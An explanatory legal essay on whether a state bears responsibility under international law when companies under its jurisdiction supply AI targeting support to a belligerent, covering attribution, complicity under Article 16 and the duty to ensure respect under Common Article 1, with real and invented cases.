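# When a State's Companies Supply AI Targeting to a Country at War: Complicity, Due Diligence and Party Status

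## What is being asked, and whose act the supply is

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to help choose what they attack, and they buy much of that capability from private companies. AI targeting support means software, data analysis or staff services that use AI to find, identify, rank or verify possible targets. The home state is the state where the supplying company is based or under whose jurisdiction it works. The belligerent is the state at war that receives the support. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties may fight an armed conflict and whom they must spare. Roscini (2026), in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, observes that most discussion of military AI under IHL concerns autonomous weapons, targeting decisions and accountability. Those topics draw attention first to the attacking state, and the legal position of a home state that carries out no attacks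 itself is less clear.

A home state may be complicit, meaning it helped another state commit an unlawful act. It may have failed in due diligence, a duty to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm but not to guarantee that they succeed. Or it may have become a party to the conflict, with the duties and exposure that this brings.

A single delivery can raise questions of both complicity and party status, but the two depend on different facts. Complicity requires an unlawful act by the belligerent. If every strike is lawful, the home state cannot be complicit in an unlawful attack, however deeply it takes part. Party status does not require an unlawful act, since a state can join a war and fight it entirely within IHL. A state that sells equipment from a distance may assist an unlawful attack without becoming a party to the war. A complicit state must stop its wrongful help and make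 good the injury it caused, whereas a party's soldiers and military equipment become lawful targets for its enemy.

### From data to strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars with the AI Now Institute, divides an AI-supported attack into six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment. In its fictional example, algorithms compare satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity. The military tracks every phone that enters one of them, a disused community centre. Software intercepts and translates a text message, and a database matches the phone to a 30-year-old man. A scoring system then uses his call records, social media and movements to rate how likely he is to belong to the opposing army. He scores seven out of ten, the threshold at which the system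 classes a person as a member. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence. A drone's object-recognition software labels the people and crates at the site, and the analyst recommends a strike.

A company can supply any one of these steps. Several human decisions separate the maker of a translation tool from the explosion, but there may be only one left after a supplier sends verified coordinates. The supplier's part does not always end at delivery. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that many of these products need monitoring, updates and refinement during use, and that some militaries will depend on the supplier's advice to operate them. SIPRI cites reports of AI used in attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, but says few cases have been publicly reported.

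### Supply at home and supply abroad

The most fully described system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets on satellite or drone video, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other means available to hit them, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq-war targeting cell with more than two thousand staff.

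The United States used Maven in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures cover the whole campaign, and Maven's share in it is uncertain. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance (Al-Monitor, 2026). Maven's role is also uncertain in the first-day strike on a primary school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps did not show that the building had been converted from military to civilian use. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

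If American forces carried out the strike, however, there is little doubt that it was an act of the United States under the law of state responsibility. Armed forces are part of the state, and their attacks are its acts whether or not software proposed the target. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, makes the same point about the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armies. When Palantir supplies American forces, its home state is also the belligerent, already a party to the war and answerable for its own attacks, so the question of whether a separate state helped does not arise. It could arise if another state used the same software, and CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users.

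Microsoft's work for Israel does cross a border. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a "standard commercial relationship" with Israel's defence ministry and said it supplied the ministry with software, professional services, its Azure cloud platform and AI services, including translation. It had also given the Israeli government limited emergency support in the weeks after 7 October 2023 to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. The company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. But it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, and its reviews did not cover the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supported.

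Allegations published three months later changed Microsoft's position. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) recounts that the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store and process vast quantities of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled specified subscriptions. His *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* said that Microsoft's business records supported elements of the reporting, including evidence on Azure storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. The reason he gave was the company's ban on mass surveillance of civilians, not targeting, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The Associated Press had gone further, describing the ministry's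 use of Azure to aid the war in Gaza in a report carried by The New Arab.

The Microsoft case is therefore a good example of cross-border supply and a weaker one of AI targeting support. Storage and translation can contribute to the early stages of an attack, but Microsoft has not confirmed that they did. Because of the Dutch data centres, the service may also have more than one home state, if a company works under the jurisdiction of the state that hosts its servers. In practice the home state will most often be the United States. The cloud, software and generative AI suppliers profiled in Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026) are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, all of them American.

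### Attribution: when a company's conduct is the state's

A legal adviser to a home state would begin with attribution, which treats the conduct of a person or company as the conduct of a state. The rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law. Maddocks (2025), in *Iran and Its Proxies*, calls the Articles the most authoritative statement of this law and regards the rules in Articles 4, 5 and 8 as customary law.

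The Commission declined to hold a state responsible for the conduct of all its nationals and registered companies, partly to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. It cites the Tellini case of 1923, which followed the assassination of members of an international border commission on Greek territory. Jurists advised the League of Nations that a state answers for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to bring the criminal to justice, in which case the state is responsible for its own neglect and not for the private act of killing.

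State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct an act of the state. The Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. The case for attributing a privately owned supplier's conduct to the state is weaker to begin with.

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, such as a ministry or an army, is the conduct of the state. A company without that status in domestic law can qualify only as a de facto organ, for which the International Court of Justice set a strict test in its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment. The company must depend completely on the state, as a mere instrument without real autonomy, and the state must exercise its control across all the company's activities. Maddocks finds that only one international court, the European Court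 of Human Rights, has held that an armed group met the test, in the case of the separatists in eastern Ukraine. Commercial technology companies look different, because a company that can refuse its government's terms is hard to describe as a mere instrument of that government. CSIS reports that in 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude model had powered Maven's language functions, refused the Pentagon's demand for terms permitting "any lawful use", and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

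Article 5 covers companies that exercise delegated public powers. Maddocks sets out three conditions: the company performs a public function for the state, domestic law empowers it to do so, and it is acting in that capacity at the time of the violation. A private railway with police powers, for example, acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. A government contract that lawfully delegates a combat function to company staff may satisfy Article 5, but a contract to build software is ordinary commerce. The Commission requires domestic law to authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority, so an ordinary export licence is not enough.

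Maddocks thinks this requirement lets states avoid responsibility too easily, since they rarely delegate combat to armed groups by law. She would also accept evidence such as coordination with officials, guidance on operations, and training. Her proposal could cover an informal arrangement between an intelligence service and a software company, but it would broaden the rule as the Commission wrote it.

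For most suppliers, the most likely route to attribution is Article 8, which covers conduct on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct said to be wrongful. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that heavy American funding and support did not make all the acts of the contra rebels attributable to the United States. Attribution required effective US control of the operations in which the violations occurred. The instructions test can be simpler to apply because, as Maddocks explains, a state that orders an act need not also supervise it, but proof of instructions is seldom available. In the same case, the court attributed the mining of Nicaraguan ports to the United States because the men who laid the mines acted on the direct instructions of US officials.

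In *Tadić* (1999) the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted a competing standard, "overall control", which requires a state to have a role in planning and supervising a group's military operations, beyond paying for and equipping it. The Commission responded that the case concerned individual criminal responsibility and which rules of IHL applied, not state responsibility. Zigane prefers the overall control test for armed groups that use AI, because opaque algorithms make it very hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. The choice of test would make little difference to an ordinary software sale, in which the home state neither plans nor supervises anything.

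Under Article 11, private conduct also becomes a state's own if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as such. Iran did this when its leaders endorsed the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran and decided to continue it. Approval alone, such as a minister applauding a company for helping an ally, is normally not enough.

Much of what a home state does is attributable to it without these special routes. A licensing office, an intelligence service and a defence ministry are all organs of the state, so an export licence, a transfer of satellite data or an intelligence agreement is the state's own act under Article 4. The Commission adds that this holds even if the act is commercial. In *Nicaragua*, the United States answered for its own support to the contras even though most of the contras' conduct was not attributed to it. A home state may therefore still have to answer for much of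 its own conduct even if the company is found to have acted privately. Attribution does not settle whether that conduct was lawful.

### Three invented cases

Firm F is based in state A. State B is at war with state C, and B's forces carry out all the strikes. In each case, A has received a United Nations report that examined 200 of B's strikes and found 30 of them unlawful, and the supply continues.

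| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B receives | F's targeting software, which B runs itself | Verified coordinates for specific strikes, 40 a day | The same coordinates, 40 a day |
| Source of the data | B | A's satellites | F |
| A's part | Licenses the export | Instructs F's staff and provides the data | None |

In case 1, F's sale remains a private act because F is not an organ of A, exercises none of A's public powers and sells on its own account. The licence permits the sale but does not order it. Licensing is A's own act, so A is responsible for allowing the export, and for leaving the licence in place after the report, if either decision breached one of its obligations.

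In case 2, by contrast, F's staff send the coordinates on A's instructions, so the sending is A's conduct under Article 8. A's provision of satellite data is its own act under Article 4, while the strikes remain B's conduct. If an employee of F sent coordinates for a building that A had told the firm to exclude, A might not be responsible for that transmission under Article 8. That would depend on whether the transmission was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it, and on whether A had effective control. If A's law had instead delegated the targeting work to F, Article 5 would apply, and A would be responsible despite the employee's disobedience, because Article 7 covers official acts that exceed instructions. Case 2 is also simpler than a real dispute because it stipulates that A gave instructions, which A and F might both deny.

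In case 3, B receives exactly what it received in case 2, but F's conduct is not attributable to A. F's registration in A does not change this, nor would contracts with A for unrelated work. A's silence after the UN report is not the clear and unequivocal adoption that Article 11 requires. F's work might even be attributable to B, if B's law had delegated target verification to F. A can therefore be responsible only for its own inaction, and only if it had a duty to restrain F.

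## Testing for aid or assistance under Article 16

A home state that licenses an export or sends satellite data may, by its own conduct, help the belligerent carry out an unlawful attack. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" and the act would also have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. The International Court of Justice accepted this rule as customary law in *Bosnian Genocide*. *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (Milanovic, 2021) adds that no state has formally opposed the rule since 2001, although the practice behind it was never very uniform. Some lawyers remain sceptical. At a 2018 meeting of officials and academics in Nottingham,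 one participant said that no case had held a state responsible for complicity (Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott, *Workshop on Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations*).

An assisting state is responsible only for its own assistance. If state B unlawfully bombs a hospital with state A's assistance, B is responsible for the bombing and A for assisting it, which can affect how much compensation A owes. Article 16 covers only help to states, so other rules govern help to armed groups. Sharing data can also be unlawful in itself, whatever the recipient does with it. Milanovic's *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (2021) gives the example of a state that passes on an ally's intelligence in breach of a treaty with that ally.

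### The act and the help

Article 16 applies only if the belligerent commits an unlawful act, and a strike that kills civilians by mistake is not always unlawful. IHL prohibits attacks aimed at civilians, indiscriminate attacks, and attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including checking the target. But commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

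*Challenges of Intelligence Sharing in Targeting Operations* (Articles of War, 2023), by two Dutch military lawyers, illustrates the difficulty with two Dutch airstrikes in 2015. In Mosul, F-16s hit a family home that planners had mistaken for an Islamic State headquarters. In Hawija, a strike on a car-bomb factory killed at least 70 civilians. Both attacks relied on insufficient intelligence, but according to the article, both may have been lawful. The Netherlands depended on its coalition partners' information because it lacked the means to verify it.

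If State A provides AI targeting support and sends State B wrong coordinates that B reasonably trusts, B's strike may be a lawful mistake. If so, A is not complicit under Article 16, however careless it was, because B committed no wrongful act. But if B knows that A's coordinates are often wrong and attacks without checking them, B may breach its own duty to take precautions.

The help must be a positive act. Money, weapons, bases, software and data can qualify, but in the Commission's view an omission cannot. The help must also contribute significantly to the wrongful act but need not be indispensable, so it is no defence that B might have found the building anyway. Coordinates that lead directly to a strike easily meet this test. A translation tool that B used weeks earlier may not, and targeting software contributes nothing to a strike if B chose the target from an informant's tip.

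Finally, an obligation with the same content must bind both states, even if it comes from different treaties. This is seldom a problem here, since all states are parties to the Geneva Conventions and the ban on attacking civilians is customary law.

### Knowledge or intent

The main dispute is over the helper's state of mind. For a state, this means the state of mind of the officials who act for it, whatever their rank. The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge. Under the Commission's official commentary, however, a state is not responsible unless its officials "intended, by the aid or assistance given, to facilitate" the wrongful conduct. The commentary is also inconsistent. Milanovic finds three references to help given "with a view to facilitating" the act, three to "deliberately" helping and two to intent, but no definition of intent. The commentary also gives "knowingly" providing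 an essential facility as an example of assistance.

Miles Jackson and Vladyslav Lanovoy, who have each written a book on complicity in international law, are among those who think knowledge is enough. On this view, a state that sells weapons to a government it knows will use them for war crimes should not escape responsibility because it wanted only the money. Supporters add that the text should prevail over the commentary, which the Commission examines less closely. They also argue that, since an official who knowingly assists a crime can be guilty under international criminal law, it would be strange to excuse the state for which the official acted.

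Helmut Aust and James Crawford, the Commission's last special rapporteur on state responsibility, read Article 16 together with its commentary and conclude that it requires intent. Supporters of this reading argue that states would accept no broader rule, and that a knowledge test would discourage useful cooperation, for example against terrorism. They point out that states often help partners with poor records, which counts against a customary rule forbidding such help. They also reject the comparison with criminal law because it protects a narrow set of values, while Article 16 applies to every rule of international law.

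Neither side's evidence is decisive. States often help abusive partners, but this may show that they break the rule rather than that the rule permits the help. The comparison with criminal law is also weaker than it appears, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires a helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while other tribunals have accepted knowledge as enough. Most governments have said nothing on the point.

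In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice did not decide whether Article 16 requires knowledge alone or an intent to facilitate as well. Bosnia accused Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, of complicity in the Srebrenica genocide of July 1995, which Bosnian Serb forces had committed with Yugoslav aid. The perpetrators were not a state, so the court used Article 16 by analogy to interpret the Genocide Convention's own ban on complicity. It held that an accomplice must at least act knowingly, which includes being aware that the perpetrators intend genocide, but did not decide whether the accomplice must share that intent. The evidence did not show that the authorities in Belgrade were clearly aware of the perpetrators' intent when they supplied the aid, partly because the perpetrators decided on the killings only shortly before carrying them out. The complicity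 claim therefore failed, although the court found a separate breach of the duty to prevent genocide.

Milanovic regards the choice between knowledge and intent as a false dilemma, because many legal systems treat a result as intended if a person is practically certain that it will follow and acts anyway. He would accept any of three states of mind:

- **Direct intent.** The helper's purpose is to facilitate the wrongful act. It is responsible even if it thought the act unlikely to happen.
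- **Indirect intent.** The helper has no such purpose but is practically certain both that the other state will commit the act and that the help will facilitate it, and it goes ahead.
- **Wilful blindness.** The helper lacks that certainty only because it deliberately avoided information that would have provided it.

On Milanovic's reading of Article 16, awareness of a risk would not be enough. He thinks a risk-based test is too broad for a rule that covers trade disputes as well as torture, and would leave such tests to more specific rules, including those of IHL. He presents his reading as an argument about what Article 16 should mean, because state practice is too thin to prove it as custom.

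### Thirty unlawful strikes in 200

In the invented cases, the UN report found 30 of B's 200 strikes, or 15 per cent, unlawful. That is stronger evidence against A than an error rate for the software would be, because it is a count of violations. An error rate would also include false identifications that an analyst catches and ones that lead to mistaken but lawful strikes.

Even so, if A knows only this figure, it cannot be practically certain that any particular strike will be unlawful, because the chance is about 15 per cent. The answer changes if A must consider a whole day's strikes together. If B attacks 40 targets a day, about six of the attacks will be unlawful, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.85⁴⁰, or more than 99.8 per cent. This assumes that the 200 strikes were typical and that the lawfulness of one strike is independent of the next. If investigators chose the strikes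 because of complaints, as they often do, 15 per cent would be too high for the campaign as a whole.

If Article 16 requires a purpose to facilitate violations, A is not responsible on these figures, because it wants B to hit lawful targets. If knowledge is enough, the result depends on whether A must know that a particular strike will be unlawful or only that some of the day's strikes will be. Milanovic's indirect intent raises the same question, because it also depends on practical certainty.

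There is some support for assessing the strikes together. Milanovic notes that even in criminal law, an accomplice who knows the general type of crime need not foresee the place, time and number of the crimes. But every large bombing campaign probably includes some unlawful strikes, so this reasoning could make almost any substantial military help wrongful, as those who favor an intent requirement fear.

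The causes of the 30 violations may therefore matter more than their number. If the causes had nothing in common, A can learn little from the report about future targets. But if the report found that B bombs family homes at night without checking who is inside, and A keeps sending B the coordinates of family homes, A can foresee the next violation much more specifically, and the case for treating that foresight as knowledge is much stronger.

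### Looking away, and relying on promises

A home state might try to avoid practical certainty by choosing not to investigate. Continuing to supply B after a credible report is not in itself wilful blindness. If A studies the report, asks B for its strike records and still cannot tell whether B has corrected the fault, it is genuinely uncertain. A could be wilfully blind if its defence ministry refused to accept the annex describing the 30 strikes, or told its satellite analysts to stop photographing bombed sites so that nobody would have to report what was there. On Milanovic's test, the information A avoided must also have been able to settle the matter. A photograph can show that a ruined building was a clinic, but not what B's commander knew when ordering the attack.

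André Nollkaemper and other scholars would also hold a state responsible if it should have known the circumstances. On that standard, A would risk being responsible soon after receiving the report. Milanovic replies that the Commission considered this standard and did not adopt it, and that it would reduce complicity to negligence. But he acknowledges the practical problem that parts of a government may not share what they know. A's foreign ministry could have the UN report on file while its licensing office, unaware of it, approves the next software update.

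Assurances and conditions matter mainly as evidence of what A expected. If B promises to check every home before attacking it, and A has good reason to believe the promise, A is not practically certain of further violations. Conditions on use also suggest that A does not want to assist violations. According to Articles of War, States often attach such conditions to intelligence but rely largely on trust for compliance. A promise that B has already broken is little evidence that A expected B to comply, and if A's officials accept it to avoid asking further questions, it may help to prove wilful blindness. With software, A can also make the licence conditional on access to B's targeting logs and on the firm's ability to suspend the service.

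### Control, joint action and peremptory norms

A state that goes beyond assistance and directs and controls another state in committing a wrongful act is responsible for the act itself under Article 17. The Commission meant domination and operational direction, not influence or advice. Even if A supplies most of B's targets, it does not meet this test as long as B's commanders remain free to reject them.

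Article 47 covers several states responsible for the same wrongful act, as when two states carry out an operation together. The line between helping and taking part is unclear. Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott report a suggestion made in Nottingham that a state was more likely to be a co-perpetrator if its involvement was integral to the wrongful act. Others were concerned that this might include a state that merely posted staff to a joint operations centre. Officers from A who approved strikes alongside B's officers would be closer to joint commission than staff who send coordinates from A.

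Article 41(2) forbids states to help maintain a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the bans on genocide and torture. A breach is serious if it involves a gross or systematic failure to comply. The article covers help given after the breach. It does not mention knowledge, because the Commission thought that a state could hardly fail to notice a breach of this kind. Milanovic objects that the wrongdoer may conceal the breach, or that the helper may know of it without realising that its help sustains the situation. A's support for individual strikes would fall under Article 41(2) only if the violations were gross or systematic and the support helped maintain a situation that they had created, such as an unlawful occupation.

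### Intelligence for the US boat strikes

Article 16 does not depend on an armed conflict, as a recent dispute over intelligence sharing shows. Since September 2025 the United States has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it says carry drugs. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) gives the death toll for the first year. The attacks have continued, and *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a strike on 30 November killed six people.

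The US government says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Michael Schmitt, Marko Milanovic and Ryan Goodman rejected this in *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, published by Just Security in November 2025. They wrote that drug trafficking is not armed violence and that the groups do not appear to have organised armed forces. Human rights law therefore applies instead of IHL, and it allows lethal force only as a last resort. They concluded that the US strikes were extrajudicial killings.

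They also argued that after 20 strikes and an announcement of more, no state sharing intelligence on boats' locations could plausibly claim ignorance. Such intelligence can contribute directly to an attack, and the ban on arbitrary killing binds every state. They concluded that partners had to stop sharing it and that diplomatic assurances were unlikely to be enough. Basmaci and Chappell (2026), in *On Notice*, also warn partners that they risk responsibility, but call the authorities on the required state of mind inconclusive. They argue that partners had at least constructive knowledge (they should have known). That alone would not satisfy Milanovic's reading of Article 16.

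The argument is simpler for the boat strikes than for AI targeting support in a war. If every boat strike is unlawful, a state that knows about the campaign also knows that the next strike will be unlawful. The same inference does not hold for B's war, because the UN report did not find most of the strikes it examined unlawful.

Several governments restricted their help. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reports that the United Kingdom stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats because it thought the US strikes on them were illegal and did not want to be complicit. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false, and a British spokesperson declined to comment on intelligence matters (Washington Examiner, *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes*, 2025). Colombia's president publicly ordered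 a halt to intelligence sharing until the strikes ended (Associated Press, *Colombia to suspend intelligence sharing with US over boat strikes*, 2025). The heads of the Dutch intelligence services said they were sharing less with the United States, and one of them cited human rights violations (Himes and Castro, *Letter to Director Gabbard Regarding Intelligence Sharing*, 2025). Canada instead set the condition that the United States not use Canadian information for the strikes. The Dominican Republic, by contrast, confirmed that it had helped locate a boat during one of the strikes (Basmaci and Chappell).

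These decisions are only weak evidence of how governments interpret Article 16. Schmitt, Milanovic and Goodman acknowledged that they could not tell whether legal advice or political caution had prompted them. Human Rights Watch's *Other Countries Should Push Back on Lawless Executions at Sea* (2025) called on US partners to publish any legal assessments of the strikes.

### The three cases under Article 16

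In case 1, granting the export licence is a positive act, but leaving it in place after the UN report is closer to an omission. Renewing the licence or approving an update would give A's critics a stronger case. They would still have to show that F's software contributed to the unlawful strikes, which is difficult when B runs it on its own data. If Article 16 requires intent, A is probably not responsible unless it wanted the violations or deliberately avoided the facts. If knowledge is enough, A might be responsible for approvals given after the report, but only if knowing that some of B's strikes will be unlawful counts as knowledge.

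In case 2, A provides the data and has F's staff send coordinates for specific strikes, so the positive act and the significant contribution are both clear, and the result depends on A's state of mind. If Article 16 requires a purpose of facilitating violations, A is not responsible. If practical certainty that some of the day's strikes would be unlawful is enough, A is responsible for helping with those that prove unlawful, under both the knowledge test and Milanovic's reading. If the certainty must relate to a particular strike, A is responsible only where its officials knew enough about the target, for example because its own satellite images showed a working school at the coordinates it sent. The case against A is stronger if it knows why the 30 strikes were unlawful and keeps sending coordinates for the same kind of target.

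In case 3, A is not responsible under Article 16, because F's transmissions are not A's conduct and A has given no help of its own. A's state of mind therefore does not matter, even if its ministers have read the UN report and know exactly what F sends to B each day.

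## Testing the duty to ensure respect and to control companies

Article 16 covers only active help, so it does not reach a home state that simply lets a company supply a belligerent. It also requires at least knowledge, so on most readings a state aware only of a risk is not responsible under it. Another rule can fill these gaps. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia was not complicit but was responsible for failing to prevent the genocide. The duty to prevent required only that Serbia should have been aware of a serious risk, and Serbia had done nothing.

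For violations of IHL in general, the nearest equivalent is Common Article 1, the opening article of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It requires every party, "in all circumstances", both to respect the Conventions and to "ensure respect" for them. Lawyers have derived three duties from it that could bind a home state:

- to ensure that people and companies under its jurisdiction respect IHL;
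- not to encourage or contribute to foreseeable violations by others;
- to use its influence over belligerents abroad to prevent or stop violations.

Most of the rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, not the 1949 Conventions. Article 1 of the Protocol repeats the Conventions' undertaking to ensure respect, but the United States and Israel never joined the Protocol. For those states, a duty to ensure respect for the targeting rules must rest largely on customary law. The International Court of Justice supported such a duty in *Nicaragua*, where it held that the obligation derives from the general principles of humanitarian law as well as from the Conventions.

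### Regulating the company

Roscini argues that a state's duty to ensure respect for IHL by persons under its jurisdiction covers technology companies, and treats it as a duty of due diligence. He argues that states should require developers of military AI to assess their systems against IHL from the design stage and to correct foreseeable faults such as inaccurate training data. Government contracts should require suppliers to prove that they have tested a system, obtained a legal review and arranged to monitor it in use. Developers should also tell military users when a system is unreliable, because operators tend to trust its recommendations too much. A state must also assess the risk of IHL violations before it authorises an export.

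Procurement terms have little effect when the customer is a foreign army, unless the company sells the same product at home. For a home state, the export assessment matters most, and one assessment may not be enough. Roscini argues for continuous legal review partly because updates, retraining and new surroundings can change how a system performs. The same reasoning would apply to an export licence granted before an update.

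Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022), argues that a state can be responsible before anyone uses an AI system. The state must design the system to comply with its obligations ("compliance-by-design"), and if it cannot, it must stop the work or add enough human involvement. A state that buys AI must test it and ask the supplier for information. These duties fall mainly on the belligerent. For the home state, Boutin relies largely on human rights law, which requires a state to regulate private actors within its jurisdiction, and she argues that a company's international structure does not excuse a state from regulating it. But the people at risk from AI targeting support are usually abroad, and Milanovic writes that the main obstacle to using human rights law against assisting states is probably the dispute over whether it applies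 beyond a state's borders.

Roscini's reading of Common Article 1 also has a weakness. The customary rule, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) formulated it in 2005, requires a party to a conflict to ensure respect by its armed forces and by others acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. That wording does not cover a company that sells on its own account. It is also unclear what "respect" requires of a supplier whose customer carries out the attacks. An employee who knowingly helps target a hospital may be an accomplice to a war crime, but one who sends coordinates in good faith has probably broken no rule of IHL, even if the strike is unlawful. Roscini avoids this difficulty by requiring states to ensure that companies do not contribute to violations, which is a broader duty than ensuring that companies do not commit them.

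### Contributing to a foreseeable violation

The duty not to contribute concerns help that the state itself gives. Milanovic finds little dispute that this duty exists, since it requires only restraint. Even Frits Kalshoven, the best-known sceptic of a broad Common Article 1, had fewer misgivings about it. Verity Robson disagrees and argues that Article 16 is the only relevant rule on complicity.

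The required state of mind is much less settled. Milanovic argues that IHL has its own complicity rule, with a standard that varies with the violation. For a minor breach, such as denying prisoners of war exercise, the Article 16 standard would be enough. For a serious one, such as a deliberate attack on civilians, a state would be responsible if it helped despite knowing of a sufficient risk that its help would be misused. Some participants at the Nottingham workshop who wanted a purpose test under Article 16 accepted a lower standard for the IHL rule because it would not extend to trade and other fields of cooperation.

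The violation must still occur and the help must contribute to it, so the assisting state's responsibility depends partly on what its partner does. Milanovic does not settle how high the risk must be. A mere possibility would be too low, because almost any aid can be misused. He considers a "real" or "substantial" risk, which may be below 50 per cent, and a stricter test that the violation be more likely than not. The ICRC would forbid weapons transfers where the risk is substantial or clear, and Milanovic sees no reason to treat intelligence differently. As with Article 16, his argument is partly about what the law should be.

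In the invented cases, a 15 per cent chance that a strike will be unlawful could count as a substantial risk, but it does not make a violation likely. The result for a single strike may therefore depend on which threshold applies. The causes of the 30 violations also matter, because the substantial-risk standard applies only to serious violations.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 contains express risk tests. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the items would be used for war crimes. Otherwise, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the items could be used for serious violations and to refuse the export if the risk is "overriding". An export can breach the treaty even if no violation follows. Boutin argues that military AI for weapons systems may be covered as a part or component, but this argument would be hard to extend to a list of coordinates. The United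 States, home to most of the large suppliers, has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

### Using influence over a belligerent abroad

The most disputed duty would require a state to act against violations by a foreign army that it neither controls nor helps. According to the ICRC's customary law study, states must use their influence, as far as possible, to stop violations. Supporters of this duty, including scholars such as Robin Geiß and Oona Hathaway, rely on the words "ensure" and "in all circumstances", on rulings of the International Court of Justice and on UN resolutions. On this view, a state need not succeed in stopping violations, but a state with close military ties to a belligerent must do more than one with none.

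Opponents, including Kalshoven, Carlo Focarelli, Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts, argue that neither the drafting history nor state practice supports such a wide duty. Britain, the United States, Canada and Israel take the same view, according to the judgment of Males and Steyn (2025) in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)*, the case about British parts for F-35 combat aircraft. Britain argued that states would have spelled out such a burden if they had intended it, and that they express opinions about the duty but don't act to enforce it. It acknowledged that it may be in the minority.

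The dispute has limited relevance to AI targeting support. Britain accepts that a state must ensure respect by everyone within its jurisdiction, and a home state can withhold its own help whether or not it has a duty to influence the belligerent. The wider duty would matter if a state had to do more than withhold help, for example by pressing the belligerent to change how it checks targets.

### Three cases about military support

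Courts have considered these duties in disputes over arms and bases, but in the three best-known recent cases no court ruled that a supplying state had breached Common Article 1.

In *Nicaragua v. Germany* (*Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations*, 2024), Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to order an immediate halt to German military aid to Israel. On 30 April 2024 the court refused by fifteen votes to one, finding that the circumstances did not require it to use its power to order interim measures. It noted Germany's licensing procedure and its figures, in which the monthly value of licences fell from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. The court did not decide whether Germany had broken the law, and it refused Germany's request to strike out the case.

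Supporters of the wide duty rely on another passage of the order, in which the court stated that every party to the Geneva Conventions, whether or not it is a party to the particular conflict, must ensure compliance with them. The court also reminded all states of their obligations on arms transfers. Judge Cleveland added that suppliers must actively find out whether weapons might be used for violations, and Judge Tladi added that Germany remained under a continuing duty of due diligence. The passage strongly supports the ICRC's position, but it is brief, and Britain objects that none of the court's cases involved serious argument on the point.

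In September 2024 the British government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with IHL. It suspended licences for equipment that might be used in Gaza but exempted F-35 parts sent to a shared international pool that Israel could draw on. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption in the F-35 case. In June 2025 Males and Steyn, in the High Court, refused permission for the claim, mainly because an English court could not rule, in a matter of defence and foreign relations, on treaties that Parliament had not made part of domestic law. If the court could rule, they would have asked only whether the government's view of international law was tenable, and they thought it was. They also found that states differed substantially over the wide duty. In November the Court of Appeal, in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), refused permission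 to appeal, in part because the minister had not claimed to apply the ordinary export criteria to the exempted parts. Neither court decided what Common Article 1 requires.

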